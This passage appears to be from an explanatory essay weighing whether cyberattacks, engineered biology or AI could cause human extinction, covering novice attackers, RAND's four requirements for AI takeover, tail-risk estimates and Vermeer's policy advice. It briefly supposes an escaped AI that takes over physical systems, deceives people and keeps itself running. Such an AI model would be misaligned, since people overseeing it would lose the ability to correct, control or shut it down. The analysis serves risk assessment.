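No cyberattack has come close to causing a global catastrophe, and human extinction would take more than greater financial losses. Repairs and manual operation would limit the harm from an attack on infrastructure, and a cyberattack would lead to nuclear war only if a government made a terrible mistake. A biological catastrophe would require laboratory work that novices mostly fail at, and an escaped AI system would need abilities that nobody has demonstrated.

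A lone novice also seems the least likely cause on every route. States have trained staff and knowledge of industrial sites, and nine have nuclear weapons. Trained scientists have the laboratory skills. A state or a leading AI laboratory could do anything a novice can do with an open-weight model, and could do it months earlier with a better model. If ruining civilisation were easy enough for a novice, somebody else would probably have done it first, or defenders would have seen smaller disasters and responded.

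States hold back because they have something to lose, and laboratories do not want to cause harm. The fact that neither has started a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about others, which leaves a gap in the last argument. This concern underlies the vulnerable world hypothesis. But people without those restraints would still need a means of causing a catastrophe, and on present evidence they lack one.

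The chance of meeting all four of RAND's requirements depends on how closely they are linked. If each had a 10% chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000, which would support the sceptics. If they were always met together, it would be 10%. Independence is doubtful, because an AI skilled enough to take over physical systems might well be skilled enough to deceive people and keep itself running. Much of the disagreement between experts could be about how likely AI is to develop these abilities together.

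### Why the claim is hard to dismiss

*Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but "cannot be ruled out". The human-made threats it names include nuclear weapons, engineered biology and AI. A cyberattack that set off one of these would not need to be as destructive itself. Several failures at once could also do more harm than the same failures would separately. During an epidemic, for example, a blackout would slow work on a vaccine, and the epidemic would slow repairs to the grid.

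Past attacks are weak evidence about the largest possible ones. Suppose that an attack at least as costly as NotPetya happens once a decade, and that the share of such attacks costing at least *k* times as much is k^(−α). An attack costing at least $10 trillion, 1,000 times as much as NotPetya, would then happen about once in 316,000 years if α is 1.5, once in 10,000 years if α is 1, and once in 316 years if α is 0.5. A handful of very large attacks is too few to show which value is right, and even a good estimate would be based on attacks from before attackers had capable agents.

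The speed of change makes the record an even less reliable guide. The statement that AI had never run a whole attack in the real world stopped being true after about five months. Experts have been wrong in both directions, though. Those who predicted the results of the laboratory trial expected AI to help much more than it did. Fast progress in software is a reason to keep testing the other obstacles, but it does not show that they are gone.

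Expected deaths illustrate Bostrom's argument that small probabilities matter. If the yearly chance of extinction by these routes were one in a million, the expected loss would be about 8,200 lives a year, not counting future generations, and at one in a billion, about eight. Nobody has derived either probability from evidence. Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but those estimates cover every way AI might cause it, and his team doubted that they were useful to policymakers.

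Vermeer does not think the remaining uncertainty justifies shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits highly. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if no novice could ever start an existential catastrophe, so governments do not need to establish how likely such a catastrophe is before they begin.
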